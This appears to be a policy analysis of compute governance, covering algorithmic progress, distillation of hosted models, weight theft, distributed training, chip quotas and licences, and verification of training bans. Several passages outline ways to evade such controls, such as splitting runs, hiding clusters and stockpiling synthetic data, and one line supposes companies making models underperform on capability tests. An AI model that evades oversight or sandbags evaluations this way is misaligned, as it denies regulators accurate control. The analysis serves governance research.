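Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that takes a run of 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁶ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in two years. At that rate, a follower with a twelfth of the leader's compute, and no way to get more, can match the leader's current model once algorithms are 12 times as efficient, which takes ln 12 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.3 years.

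Threefold a year is probably too low an estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found improvement of two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold a year, or ninefold among the models with the most efficient algorithms of their time, by comparing models' abilities with their training compute and release dates. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold.

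| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute in two years for an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today | Value of a 12-fold lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.3 years |
| 6× | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.4 years |
| 9× | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 years |
| 60× | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | 7 months |

Sixfold is the best single figure, but it is very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* itself gives a range from no improvement to 50-fold. Some of the measured improvement may also come from distillation. If a small model learned from a large one, its training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the large model, so its algorithms look better than they are.

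Real followers also acquire more chips. If a follower's compute grows fivefold a year, as compute for the largest training runs has, and it learns of new algorithms when the leader does, its effective compute grows 30-fold a year. A 12-fold lead then lasts about nine months and a sixfold lead about six. An estimate based on chips alone put the sixfold American lead over China at 13 months. Six months is much closer to the current gap, which forecasters put at four to eight months.

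Many algorithmic improvements work best in large training runs, so developers with less compute benefit less from them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers in which a technique might save about 10 percent at 10²⁰ FLOP but make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a published estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years with its own experiments, which suggest that the gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP could be only 20-fold. That is 2.7-fold a year for large runs and 1.35-fold for tiny ones. A government that confines a rival to small clusters therefore also denies it some of the benefit of better algorithms.

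AI progress may be speeding up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this, and tentatively attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. Its estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and the twofold estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. If algorithmic progress doubled in speed, a sixfold gain would take six months instead of a year.

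Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found a sudden acceleration in how well OpenAI's models predict text. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the recent rate partly reflects catching up and may not last.

Even the sixfold rate quickly weakens a fixed compute threshold. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take less than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in about 15 months. The roughly 758 H100s that a Chinese company may rent abroad without a licence would need 53 years to train a match for Grok 4 today, but only about three months if training started three years from now. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the European Commission can at least update its threshold without full parliamentary approval.

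Much algorithmic research could continue under a halt to training. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined 36 past innovations and found that even stringent compute caps would have allowed half of them. Existing models could also keep helping researchers. A halt would make it harder to test ideas that only work at large scale, but its compute ceiling would still have to fall as algorithms improved. At the sixfold annual rate, developers could match Grok 4 in three and a half years within the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, unless the research ban in the same agreement slowed progress. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that governments rarely try to monitor or shape algorithmic research, largely because of the political and practical difficulties.

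### Who benefits from efficiency

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects of falling costs. They write the performance of a model as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *i* is the money a developer spends on training compute, *f*ₕ converts money into operations, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Better chips improve *f*ₕ and better algorithms improve *f*ₐ.

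The "access effect" is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that the same money buys a better model, which helps the richest developers too. Suppose a leader can afford 10²⁶ FLOP and a follower 10²⁴. After two years of sixfold annual progress, the follower can do what would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, and the leader what would take 3.6 × 10²⁷. The follower has nearly caught up with the leader's old model, but the leader is still a hundredfold ahead.

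People who worry most about the access effect think some abilities are dangerous no matter who else has them. A model that can help someone start a pandemic doesn't become safe when a better one appears. On this view, a compute threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, and each reduction brings more developers under the rule. *The Closing Window* predicts that controlling AI through compute will become infeasible if this continues. At the extreme, a single consumer graphics card might be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

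People who emphasise the performance effect point out that new dangers will usually appear first in the largest developers' models. A government can then watch a handful of companies and raise the threshold as the frontier advances. Pilz and colleagues think this would address the most severe risks, at least for a time. The leading developers could use their better models to prepare defences before others caught up, as Anthropic's partners did when they used Claude Mythos Preview to fix software.

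Who is right depends on whether defenders can use a better model. In cybersecurity they often can, because the model may find a flaw before attackers do. This may not hold in biology, where Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. A leader's advantage also shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling, because followers eventually reach it too. Some specialised models also need far too little compute to reach a compute threshold. Training the protein model AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP.

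A halt would mainly suppress the performance effect. The most dangerous models would stop getting more dangerous, but better algorithms and cheaper chips would still let more people build something similar.

### Distillation from hosted models

Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can distil a stronger hosted model without permission by sending it huge numbers of requests and training its own model on the answers. It can also use the hosted model to write practice tasks for reinforcement learning, or to grade its own model's attempts.

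Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with the company's models. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them. It redirected nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, reports that by September Anthropic had observed nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, many more than by February. Anthropic linked 151 million of them, from May to July, to Alibaba. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. These exchanges with Claude took place despite Anthropic's complete ban on Chinese customers.

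In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models and called distillation the core of their development strategy. According to the advisory, Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kimi K3 was out by mid-July, when Fable 5 had been on public sale for less than three weeks in total. If the agencies are right, a short period of public access can be enough for useful distillation.

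The advisory gives little evidence for these claims, and some of its dates are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5, released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures show how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. The number of exchanges indicates how hard a company tried to copy a model, but doesn't measure how much its own model improved.

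Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls. Chinese progress can look like proof that the controls have failed when it partly comes from American models, and distilling on a large scale requires advanced chips. The first point is reasonable, but the second is weaker. If each of the 151 million exchanges yielded 2,000 tokens, training a model with 100 billion weights on all of them would take

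6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (151 × 10⁶ × 2,000) ≈ 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

This is less than 2 percent of the EU's threshold, and 758 rented H100s could finish it in about a week. Reinforcement learning on the collected tasks would take more compute, and the company would need a good model to start with. Chip controls can limit both, but they can hardly prevent the copying itself.

The agencies recommend that American developers look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find with one another and with cloud companies, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Individual requests often look harmless, so a company has to notice thousands of similar ones across many accounts. Altering answers could make distillation less rewarding, but an honest customer mistaken for a distiller would get worse answers.

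American firms also build specialised training data and sell it to Chinese AI companies, as Dagher (2026) explains in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*. Policymakers have focused on chips and ignored these sales, although Dagher believes existing law would let them intervene.

A halt to training would leave followers with no stronger models to distil, but they could keep learning from the models already on sale until they caught up. To prevent that, a government would also have to restrict access to those models.

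### Published and stolen weights

Distillation transfers only part of a model's ability, but someone with a copy of the weights has the whole model. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download the result of a training run that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Pilz and colleagues call this kind of spread irreversible.

Open-weight models are now good enough for this to matter. Dagher describes Kimi K3 as within reach of the American frontier models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that another open-weight model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from patches that had not yet reached users. This was a controlled test, but criminals could download the same model. GLM's developer, Z.AI, is one of the six companies in the American advisory, which accuses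 it of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. Distillation can therefore transfer an ability from a closed model to an open one, which anyone can download.

After Kimi K3 appeared, the White House considered banning businesses from using Chinese models. A ban might protect American companies from hidden flaws in those models, but it would not remove copies people already have, and criminals would ignore it. The US government can regulate what American developers publish, but it has no such power over Chinese developers. Once a model is public, the remaining countermeasure is better defence, such as getting software patches to users faster.

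Theft of model weights is harder to measure, because a thief copies the weights and leaves the original in place. The countermeasure is weight security, for which RAND describes five levels, but its success is equally hard to confirm. A stolen frontier model could be more harmful than a published one, because the developer may have kept it private due to its dangerous abilities.

An international halt would prevent anyone from building stronger models that could be published or stolen, but it would not affect the copies of existing models that people already have. Even the strict chip limits in Scher and colleagues' agreement would leave many of these copies usable. A cluster of sixteen H100s would be small enough to escape monitoring, and it has 1,280 gigabytes of memory. That is enough to run a model with a trillion weights, which needs about 1,000 gigabytes if each weight takes up one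 byte.

Owners of the weights could also modify them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pretraining. One percent of Grok 4's estimated compute would be 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the agreement would forbid a run of that size. But a fine-tuning run a thousand times smaller would need no approval, and it might be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

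### More computation at the time of use

A developer can get more out of a finished model by using more compute on each question. The model can reason at length before answering, try the same problem many times, or divide the work among several agents. Suppose a model solves a programming problem in 2 percent of its attempts and a test can recognise a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of producing at least one correct solution. In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. Repeated attempts also work badly when correct answers are hard to recognise.

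*Beyond Training* (2026) warns that a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can show frontier-level ability this way. A rule that counts only training compute will miss it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had already argued that both the EU's threshold and the 10²⁶ FLOP trigger in President Biden's revoked order relied too heavily on the idea that progress comes from larger pretraining runs.

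OpenAI's record supports Caputo. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-5.2 scored little better on pretraining than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period came from training done after pretraining and from models that reason before they answer. Pretraining still matters, however, since it has begun to improve quickly again.

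In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much models improve without better pretraining. Ivanov compared the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models on a general index of ability with how well their underlying pretrained models predicted text. With the quality of pretraining held constant, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. By this measure, about half of the progress would have continued without better pretraining. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models.

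Using models this way is also getting cheaper. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost about $59 in two years, and someone with a twelfth of a rival's budget could afford the same performance about a year later.

Peak chip speed, which the American export rules use, understates growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents. Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that this capacity grew almost twice as much as the world's raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold.

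Regulators could test models with generous compute, but the results would still tend to understate the models' capabilities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that a score from a test with limited compute may be only a lower bound, especially for newer models that can make better use of extra compute. Regulators could also look for unusually heavy inference, but *Beyond Training* predicts that this will become less effective because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run a powerful model as well as to train it.

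A halt to training would not stop people from getting more capability out of existing models by running more attempts. It might make this easier, since companies would have more chips free for inference. Chip controls do better, because every additional attempt takes time on a chip. A country with a twelfth of its rival's chips can't run as many capable agents, but it can still concentrate its chips on a few important problems. A criminal who wants one working attack on a browser may need only $1,000.

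### Training over many small sites

Pretraining is hard to split between sites because chips must communicate constantly, but newer methods need much less communication. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish distributed training, in which a developer connects several clusters, from decentralised training, in which volunteers contribute their own hardware. Both make a training run harder to detect and shut down, and a developer can also split its compute so that each part stays below a legal threshold.

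Decentralised training is still small in scale. The largest models that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions have about 10 billion weights, a hundredth the size of the largest open-weight model in Ivanov's sample. Distributed training by a single well-funded organisation is a greater threat to a halt on training.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines this threat under conditions deliberately made difficult for the organisation doing the training. No site has more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, the limit Scher and colleagues propose, and the sites communicate over household internet connections. The organisation has at most two years. The authorities monitor internet traffic, electricity and water use, satellite images and heat, and inspect any building they suspect.

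Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, 16 H100s can perform roughly 4 × 10²³ operations in two years. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore need at least 25 sites of this size, and one of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 250, with 4,000 chips that cost about $125 million at 2025 prices. Slow connections would increase these numbers. A government or a large company could afford this, but it would have to keep hundreds of sites and their staff secret for two years.

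Unlike the others, this channel is a way to break a halt already in force or to get around a limit on rented chips. Kryś and colleagues point out that export controls remain relevant, since spreading chips over many sites doesn't reduce the number a developer needs. A halt that relied only on watching large data centres could completely miss a training run spread out in this way. If the authorities also tracked every new chip from the factory, they might notice that 4,000 were missing.

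## Limiting what computing power may be used for

A government that has found a developer's chips still has to decide what the developer may do with them. It could let the chips keep running but restrict the work, so that a company could serve its customers without training a stronger model. Of all the alternatives to a halt, such rules come closest to replacing it, because they apply to training itself. They take four main forms:

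- **Quotas** reserve shares of a company's computing power for particular kinds of work.
- **Caps** limit the number of operations that may go into a single training run.
- **Renewable licences** give each chip a budget of operations. A chip that has used up its budget stops until an authority grants more.
- **Inference-only hardware** can run finished models but can't efficiently train large ones.

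### The 70/25/5 quota

The AI Futures Project suggests that each frontier company use at least 70 percent of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. That would leave up to 5 percent for capability work, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents that do research.

A company with 1,000,000 H100s would then have 700,000 serving customers, 250,000 doing safety research and 50,000 left for capability work. OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development in 2025. A company that had been using the same share for capability work would have to cut that work from 500,000 chips to 50,000. The effective reduction would be smaller, because safety research also teaches a company how to make better models. The AI Futures Project assumes that this benefit would equal capability work on another 5 percent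 of the company's chips, which makes the cut fivefold instead of tenfold.

The table shows the largest training run the company could complete in 90 days if it used all its free chips at half their peak speed.

| Share free for capability work | Chips | Largest run in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 5% | 50,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1% | 10,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
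| 0% | 0 | None |

With 5 percent of its chips, the company could still match the estimated compute used to train Grok 4 in about eight months, though it would have none left for experiments. Even one chip in a thousand could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in Scher and colleagues' proposed halt.

A percentage quota also allows more training as the company buys more chips. If its fleet grew tenfold in two years, 5 percent would be 500,000 chips, as many as it used for all its research before the quota. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the government to measure how capable the companies' models are and adjust the quotas accordingly. Companies might try to make their models do badly on these tests, but the group thinks auditors could probably catch them.

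If the government raised the inference share to 100 percent, all 1,000,000 chips could be used only to serve customers, and the company would have to leave any spare ones idle. This is the AI Futures Project's temporary national pause, in which controlling compute and halting training become the same policy. It is stricter than a ban on training in one way, because the company also couldn't use those chips to run its existing models for its own research. The company would also lose the compute for safety research.

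If the quota is below 100 percent, a developer could try to use its customers to get around it. An outside firm might rent a model, have it produce training data and sell the data back to the developer. The developer could also train on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both practices.

The safety quota is harder to police, because the same research often makes a model both safer and more capable, and the company understands its research better than any regulator. Requiring publication is meant to solve this problem, since a company that secretly used its safety chips for capability work would pay for all of that work and have to share the results with its competitors. But if it had to publish everything, it might keep its best code out of the experiments, which would make the research less informative about its real models. The group would start with a quota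 of 5 percent, allow some redactions, and raise the quota to 25 percent only if the system produced useful safety research without too much capability progress.

Fixed quotas also gain time at the wrong stage. The AI Futures Project expects most of the delay to come while models are still relatively weak, but extra time is most valuable later, when models are more dangerous and can help with safety research. It estimates that the nine-month rule for AI research would slow the later stages more.

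### Caps, licences and restricted hardware

Enforcing a cap on a training run requires adding up the operations that thousands of chips contribute to it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes how hardware might do this. A secure processor beside each chip would attach a digital receipt to every intermediate result, showing how much computation had gone into it. The next processor would add the computation its own chip had done. An inspector could trace the receipts back to the start of training to calculate the total behind a finished set of weights, and the hardware could stop a run before it passed the limit.

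These processors don't exist yet and would take several years to develop. A developer might also split a large run into smaller ones that each stayed below the cap.

Licensing could start sooner, because firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, could enforce licences on existing hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* estimated in 2025 that this would need less than a year of research. Intel already sells server processors with features that customers can unlock later. A licence could come on a physical disk, so the system would work in data centres without an internet connection.

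An H100 running at half its peak speed would use up a licence for 10²¹ operations in about 23 days. An authority could therefore shut down a fleet of these chips in just over three weeks by not renewing their licences. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, a plan from a group that campaigns for a halt, would give one licensing body the cryptographic keys for all AI chips.

However, firmware is fairly easy to tamper with, and a determined government might forge licences. A simple budget also counts every operation the same way, whether the chip is used to run a model or train one. A thousand chips with licences for 10²¹ operations each could together complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations. To prevent training without stopping other work, the authority has to find out what the owner is using the chips for before it renews the licence.

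Another option is to limit how many chips can work together, either by restricting the connections between them or by building the limit into the chips. Restricting the connections would be quick, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models with about a hundredth of the communication that developers used to need. Restricting connections is therefore becoming less useful.

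The most restrictive chip would have one model's weights built into its metal, so that it could run no other model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes this as theoretically possible but unlikely to suit the industry, because each model would need its own manufacturing process and developers release new models often. A more flexible inference-only chip would let owners change the model but make training inefficient. Barnett and colleagues judged in 2025 that developing such a chip would take significant engineering work.

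### Telling training from inference

Governments could also try to make existing data centres inference-only by replacing the fast cables between racks of chips with slow ones. During ordinary training, chips constantly exchange large updates to the model's weights, whereas during inference they mostly exchange text, which takes up much less space.

In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer estimates how slow each rack's data connection could be. In late 2025, Google had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents and processed 480 trillion tokens a month, which is about 6,000 tokens, or around 20 kilobytes, per second for each rack of 100 chips. A limit of 100 kilobytes per second per rack would therefore leave some room for ordinary text inference, but not for video.

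A full update for a model with a trillion weights takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each weight needs one byte. Sending it at 100 kilobytes per second would take almost four months. Since a large run needs thousands of updates, conventional pretraining would take centuries. Developers can send smaller and less frequent updates, but the limit would still be a serious obstacle.

It would hinder reinforcement learning much less, because most of the computation is inference, which a developer could run on its declared chips while a small hidden cluster adjusted the weights. Clymer therefore expects slow cables and the existing prototypes for checking inference to have little effect on training.

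To be confident of a substantial delay, Clymer would want at least one of three stricter checks. Inspectors could account for more than 95 percent of the computation on the declared chips, have the chips' memory erased every few minutes, or make sure that less than 0.01 percent of the output came from anything other than the declared model. The prototypes allowed about 1 percent. The 95 percent figure reflects the possibility that a country has hidden 5 percent of its chips. Intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden military equipment had a median error of 15 percent.

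Any of these checks might delay training by at least a year with present algorithms. Clymer first called it an open question whether anyone could build them at short notice, but later decided it was probably feasible. Erasing memory may be the hardest. An early test took about 24 hours per rack and apparently left over 100 terabytes untouched. All three checks also depend on training needing more communication than inference, and a sufficiently capable AI might invent training methods that don't need more.

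Synthetic data is another problem, because producing it requires only inference. A model writes programs, explanations or conversations, and another model can learn from them months later. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that inspectors examine the later training run, including its code and data. An agreement could limit how much AI-generated data a developer uses, which models produce it or what subjects it covers. But inspectors could only examine training on monitored chips, so a secret data centre could still use the data. A company could also store synthetic data during a full halt and train on it afterwards, which would add to the compute overhang.

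A permitted model can also help people design a better one. A request to make a program run faster looks much the same whether the program belongs to a bank or to an AI developer. Barnett and colleagues think developers could already write a ban on AI research into the specifications for how their models should behave. That might work for hosted models, but the owner of an open-weight model could train it to ignore the ban.

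### What inspectors can verify

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says it is possible, now or in the near future, to verify where computing power is and how its owners divide it between training and inference. But Peigné, Nguyen and Wang say in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that compute thresholds still depend on companies' own reports, because there is no technical method for verifying training. The evidence needed also depends on who is checking. An auditor whom a company has to let in can learn a lot by reading documents and talking to employees, but a rival country needs evidence that a hostile government couldn't fake.

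Barnett and colleagues rated the main methods in 2025. "High" means that no technological obstacle remains, "medium" that the method needs significant work, and "low" that no working prototype exists.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Number of chips and how they are connected | Undeclared sites | High |
| Monitoring of a data centre's cables and activity | Signs of large training runs | Training that resembles inference | High |
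| Auditors inside companies | What employees and models are working on | Work that employees conceal | Medium |
| Secure mechanisms in the chips | Which computations a chip has performed | Chips without the mechanism | Low |
| Location checks in the chips | Where a chip is | What it is doing | Low |

Barnett and colleagues examined five plans for a halt. Most rely on some methods with low readiness, and most also need good security for model weights and limits on open releases. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* likewise proposes a "compute pause button" that would combine restrictions in the hardware, records of where chips go, and legal powers over sales and production. The records matter because a licence that chips enforce automatically is of little use if nobody knows who owns the unlicensed chips.

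Human inspectors may be enough to start with. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which inspectors work alongside a company's staff, question them and examine the hardware. The inspectors could use AI agents to search the company's records for possible violations. AI Frontiers argues that governments don't have to wait for privacy-preserving technology. This is plausible within one country, but between the United States and China, each side would be giving the other's inspectors access to its most valuable commercial and military secrets.

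Outside monitoring exposes less about a customer's work, but it is also weaker evidence of what the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that cloud companies already collect much of the necessary data for billing and fraud detection, and that software can use it to look for training runs. Power consumption is a poor guide by itself, because climate simulations and financial models can also keep thousands of chips busy for weeks.

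Network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, could provide stronger evidence without exposing that data. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that owners could add to existing chips. Inspectors would receive only hashes, short codes that reveal nothing about the data but would stop matching if anyone changed it. They would later pick some hashes at random and require the owner to supply the original data. A sealed computer inside the data centre would then check whether the declared model produced the answers in that data.

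Random checks can be very effective against large-scale cheating. If inspectors check one exchange in a million and a developer makes five million forbidden ones, the inspectors have a 99.3 percent chance of catching at least one. They would also need a way to tell cheating from technical faults, because a treaty wouldn't last long if every fault led to an accusation.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data that enters and leaves a cluster. The records would show what the chips had been doing, but somebody would still have to decide whether the work was allowed. The method also would not find chips that the owner never declared.

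Another possibility is to check how the work is organised. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* notes that inference divides into small, separate jobs. Each answer depends on a fixed model and a limited amount of text, whereas each step of a training run builds on the steps before it. If a data centre can prove that all its work divides in this way, it can't also be training a frontier model, even with an algorithm designed to evade the check. The owner wouldn't have to reveal any confidential information.

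Peigné and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A developer could use them to prove facts about a training run while keeping its methods secret. Their main disadvantage is the computation they require. Proving that a model produced a particular token can take over a million times as much computation as producing it. If inspectors asked for a proof of one token in a billion, the proofs would add only 0.1 percent to the total computation. But if each proof also had to cover 10,000 earlier tokens, the proofs would take ten times as much computation as the original work, and inspectors would have to ask for far fewer.

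Location checks are closer to widespread use. A trusted server sends a chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within one millisecond can't be more than 150 kilometres away. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that its developers have demonstrated the technique on H100s, which is more progress than Barnett and colleagues' rating from the year before suggests.

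In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirement in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says representatives of Nvidia, an association member, privately told him they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about it.

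In November, Congress was considering whether to include the bill in the annual defence act. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose between signals, inspections and other methods. The department would have a year to introduce the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be unannounced, so a smuggler might have time to move the evidence.

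The proposed Chip Security Act would do little to restrict what people use chips for. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* stresses that the bill cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that limits how a chip works. That reassures buyers, but a government enforcing a halt could then use the bill to help find chips without gaining a way to shut them down.

Technical evidence can't remove the need for trust. The AI Futures Project's plan for an international slowdown would have countries declare and modify about 99 percent of the world's AI compute. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that many of the necessary systems don't exist. Even if they did, countries would still have to trust each other's declarations, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. Countries also need a reason to stay in an agreement,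 which monitoring can't provide even when it detects violations.

### The danger of concentrated power

Whoever decides how people may use computer chips has a lot of power over those people. A government could refuse licences to a company that criticised it, or use inspections to read private conversations. Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously fear that strict controls could help create a permanent authoritarian government, especially when democracy is already weakening. They accept some export controls and know-your-customer rules, but think the risk of authoritarianism grows as controls get stricter and could exceed the risk from AI itself.

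Supporters of controls often compare chips to uranium, whose production also depends on specialised equipment from relatively few companies. Critics reply that uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can check that a power station's fuel doesn't end up in a bomb, and they don't need to know what anybody does with the electricity. Chips have countless uses, so inspectors may have to look at what the chips are computing to know whether it is harmful. The critics know of no method that would identify dangerous work while protecting everyone else's privacy.

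New verification methods may partly answer the privacy objection. If a data centre could prove that it wasn't training a frontier model, nobody would have to examine its customers' requests. But this only works for rules against training. To find out whether somebody is using an existing model to design a weapon, a company or an inspector has to read what they asked it. The privacy objection is therefore stronger against controls on inference than against a ban on large training runs.

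AI also differs from uranium in a way that favours stricter controls. A country that has enriched half the uranium for a bomb still has to do all the work of enriching the other half, but a developer with a strong model can use it to build the next one faster. Inspectors therefore have less time to respond to a violation.

People often reply to the privacy objection that governments would only have to watch a few large data centres. Home computers fall far below even the strict limit of 16 H100s in Scher and colleagues' agreement. But those data centres can serve hundreds of millions of people, so bad monitoring could expose all their conversations.

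The limit might also have to fall. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers, but say this may not be possible if dangerous models spread or become much cheaper to train. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, by 2029 a single H100 could match the results of today's 10²⁴ FLOP run in about three and a half months. Small runs probably benefit less from new algorithms, which would delay this. Still, a control that begins with a few companies could eventually have to cover many individuals. Some plans for a halt ban algorithmic research partly to prevent this, but that would restrict what scientists may study.

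Quotas are harder to abuse than licences. The AI Futures Project points out that a quota applies equally to every frontier company, so a government can't easily use it to punish one of them. Officials could take a bribe to overlook a violation, but a clear numerical rule makes that easier to discover. Licences give officials more discretion, and the US government's different treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 suggests how they might use it. Requiring several independent bodies to approve any refusal of a licence would make abuse harder, but it would also slow the response to an emergency.

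### Whether a halt carries the same danger

An enforced halt needs many of the same controls, and the inspections and interviews in Scher and colleagues' agreement would be at least as intrusive as a quota. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand international authority over AI, but they argue that governments would need much more invasive ones to control dangerous AI once somebody had built it.

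Simpler halts may need less surveillance. To stop the production of new chips, inspectors have to watch factories, but they don't need to know what anyone does with a computer. If a data centre's power is off, there are no conversations to monitor. The AI Futures Project thinks that if governments hadn't prepared for an international pause, it might have to begin with each country temporarily switching off most of its chips. This would be enormously disruptive, because people would lose the use of existing models too. Governments can avoid that disruption by allowing some work to continue, but they then have to check what the chips are being used for.

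Within this range, a 100 percent inference quota gives officials relatively little discretion. They have to make sure nobody is training a model, but they don't have to decide which company's training is safe enough. A system that approves training runs one at a time preserves more of the benefits of AI, but also gives officials more opportunities to favour their friends.

The danger also depends on whether the government has to obey its own rules. AI can concentrate power without any controls on chips, for example by making it cheap to watch an entire population. A government would make this worse if it stopped private companies from training stronger models but let its army and police continue. An international halt could guard against this by letting rival countries inspect each other's state projects. A national quota lacks that outside check, so the law would have to cover the government's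 own data centres and allow courts or the legislature to inspect them.

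## What evidence would show the controls working

Whether a control works depends on what its supporters expect it to do, because a company can pass every inspection and still build a more dangerous model than its last one.

### Three meanings of "working"

The least a control can achieve is compliance. It achieves more if it changes what somebody can do, for instance by leaving a developer with too few chips for a large training run. It substitutes for a halt only if that change reduces the danger about as much as a halt would.

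The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 clearly met the first standard, because Anthropic disabled the model within hours. It also changed what customers could do for 18 days. It is much less clear that the order made anyone safer, because attackers could apparently find the same software flaws with other models.

People often mistake evidence that sellers take the controls seriously for evidence that the controls make the world safer. After the November rule on remote access, Nvidia reportedly told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four countries, which is good evidence that sellers took the rule seriously. To show that the rule is slowing Chinese AI, we would also need to know how much computing power Chinese developers would have had without it. Whether it makes the world safer depends on what American companies did with the extra lead.

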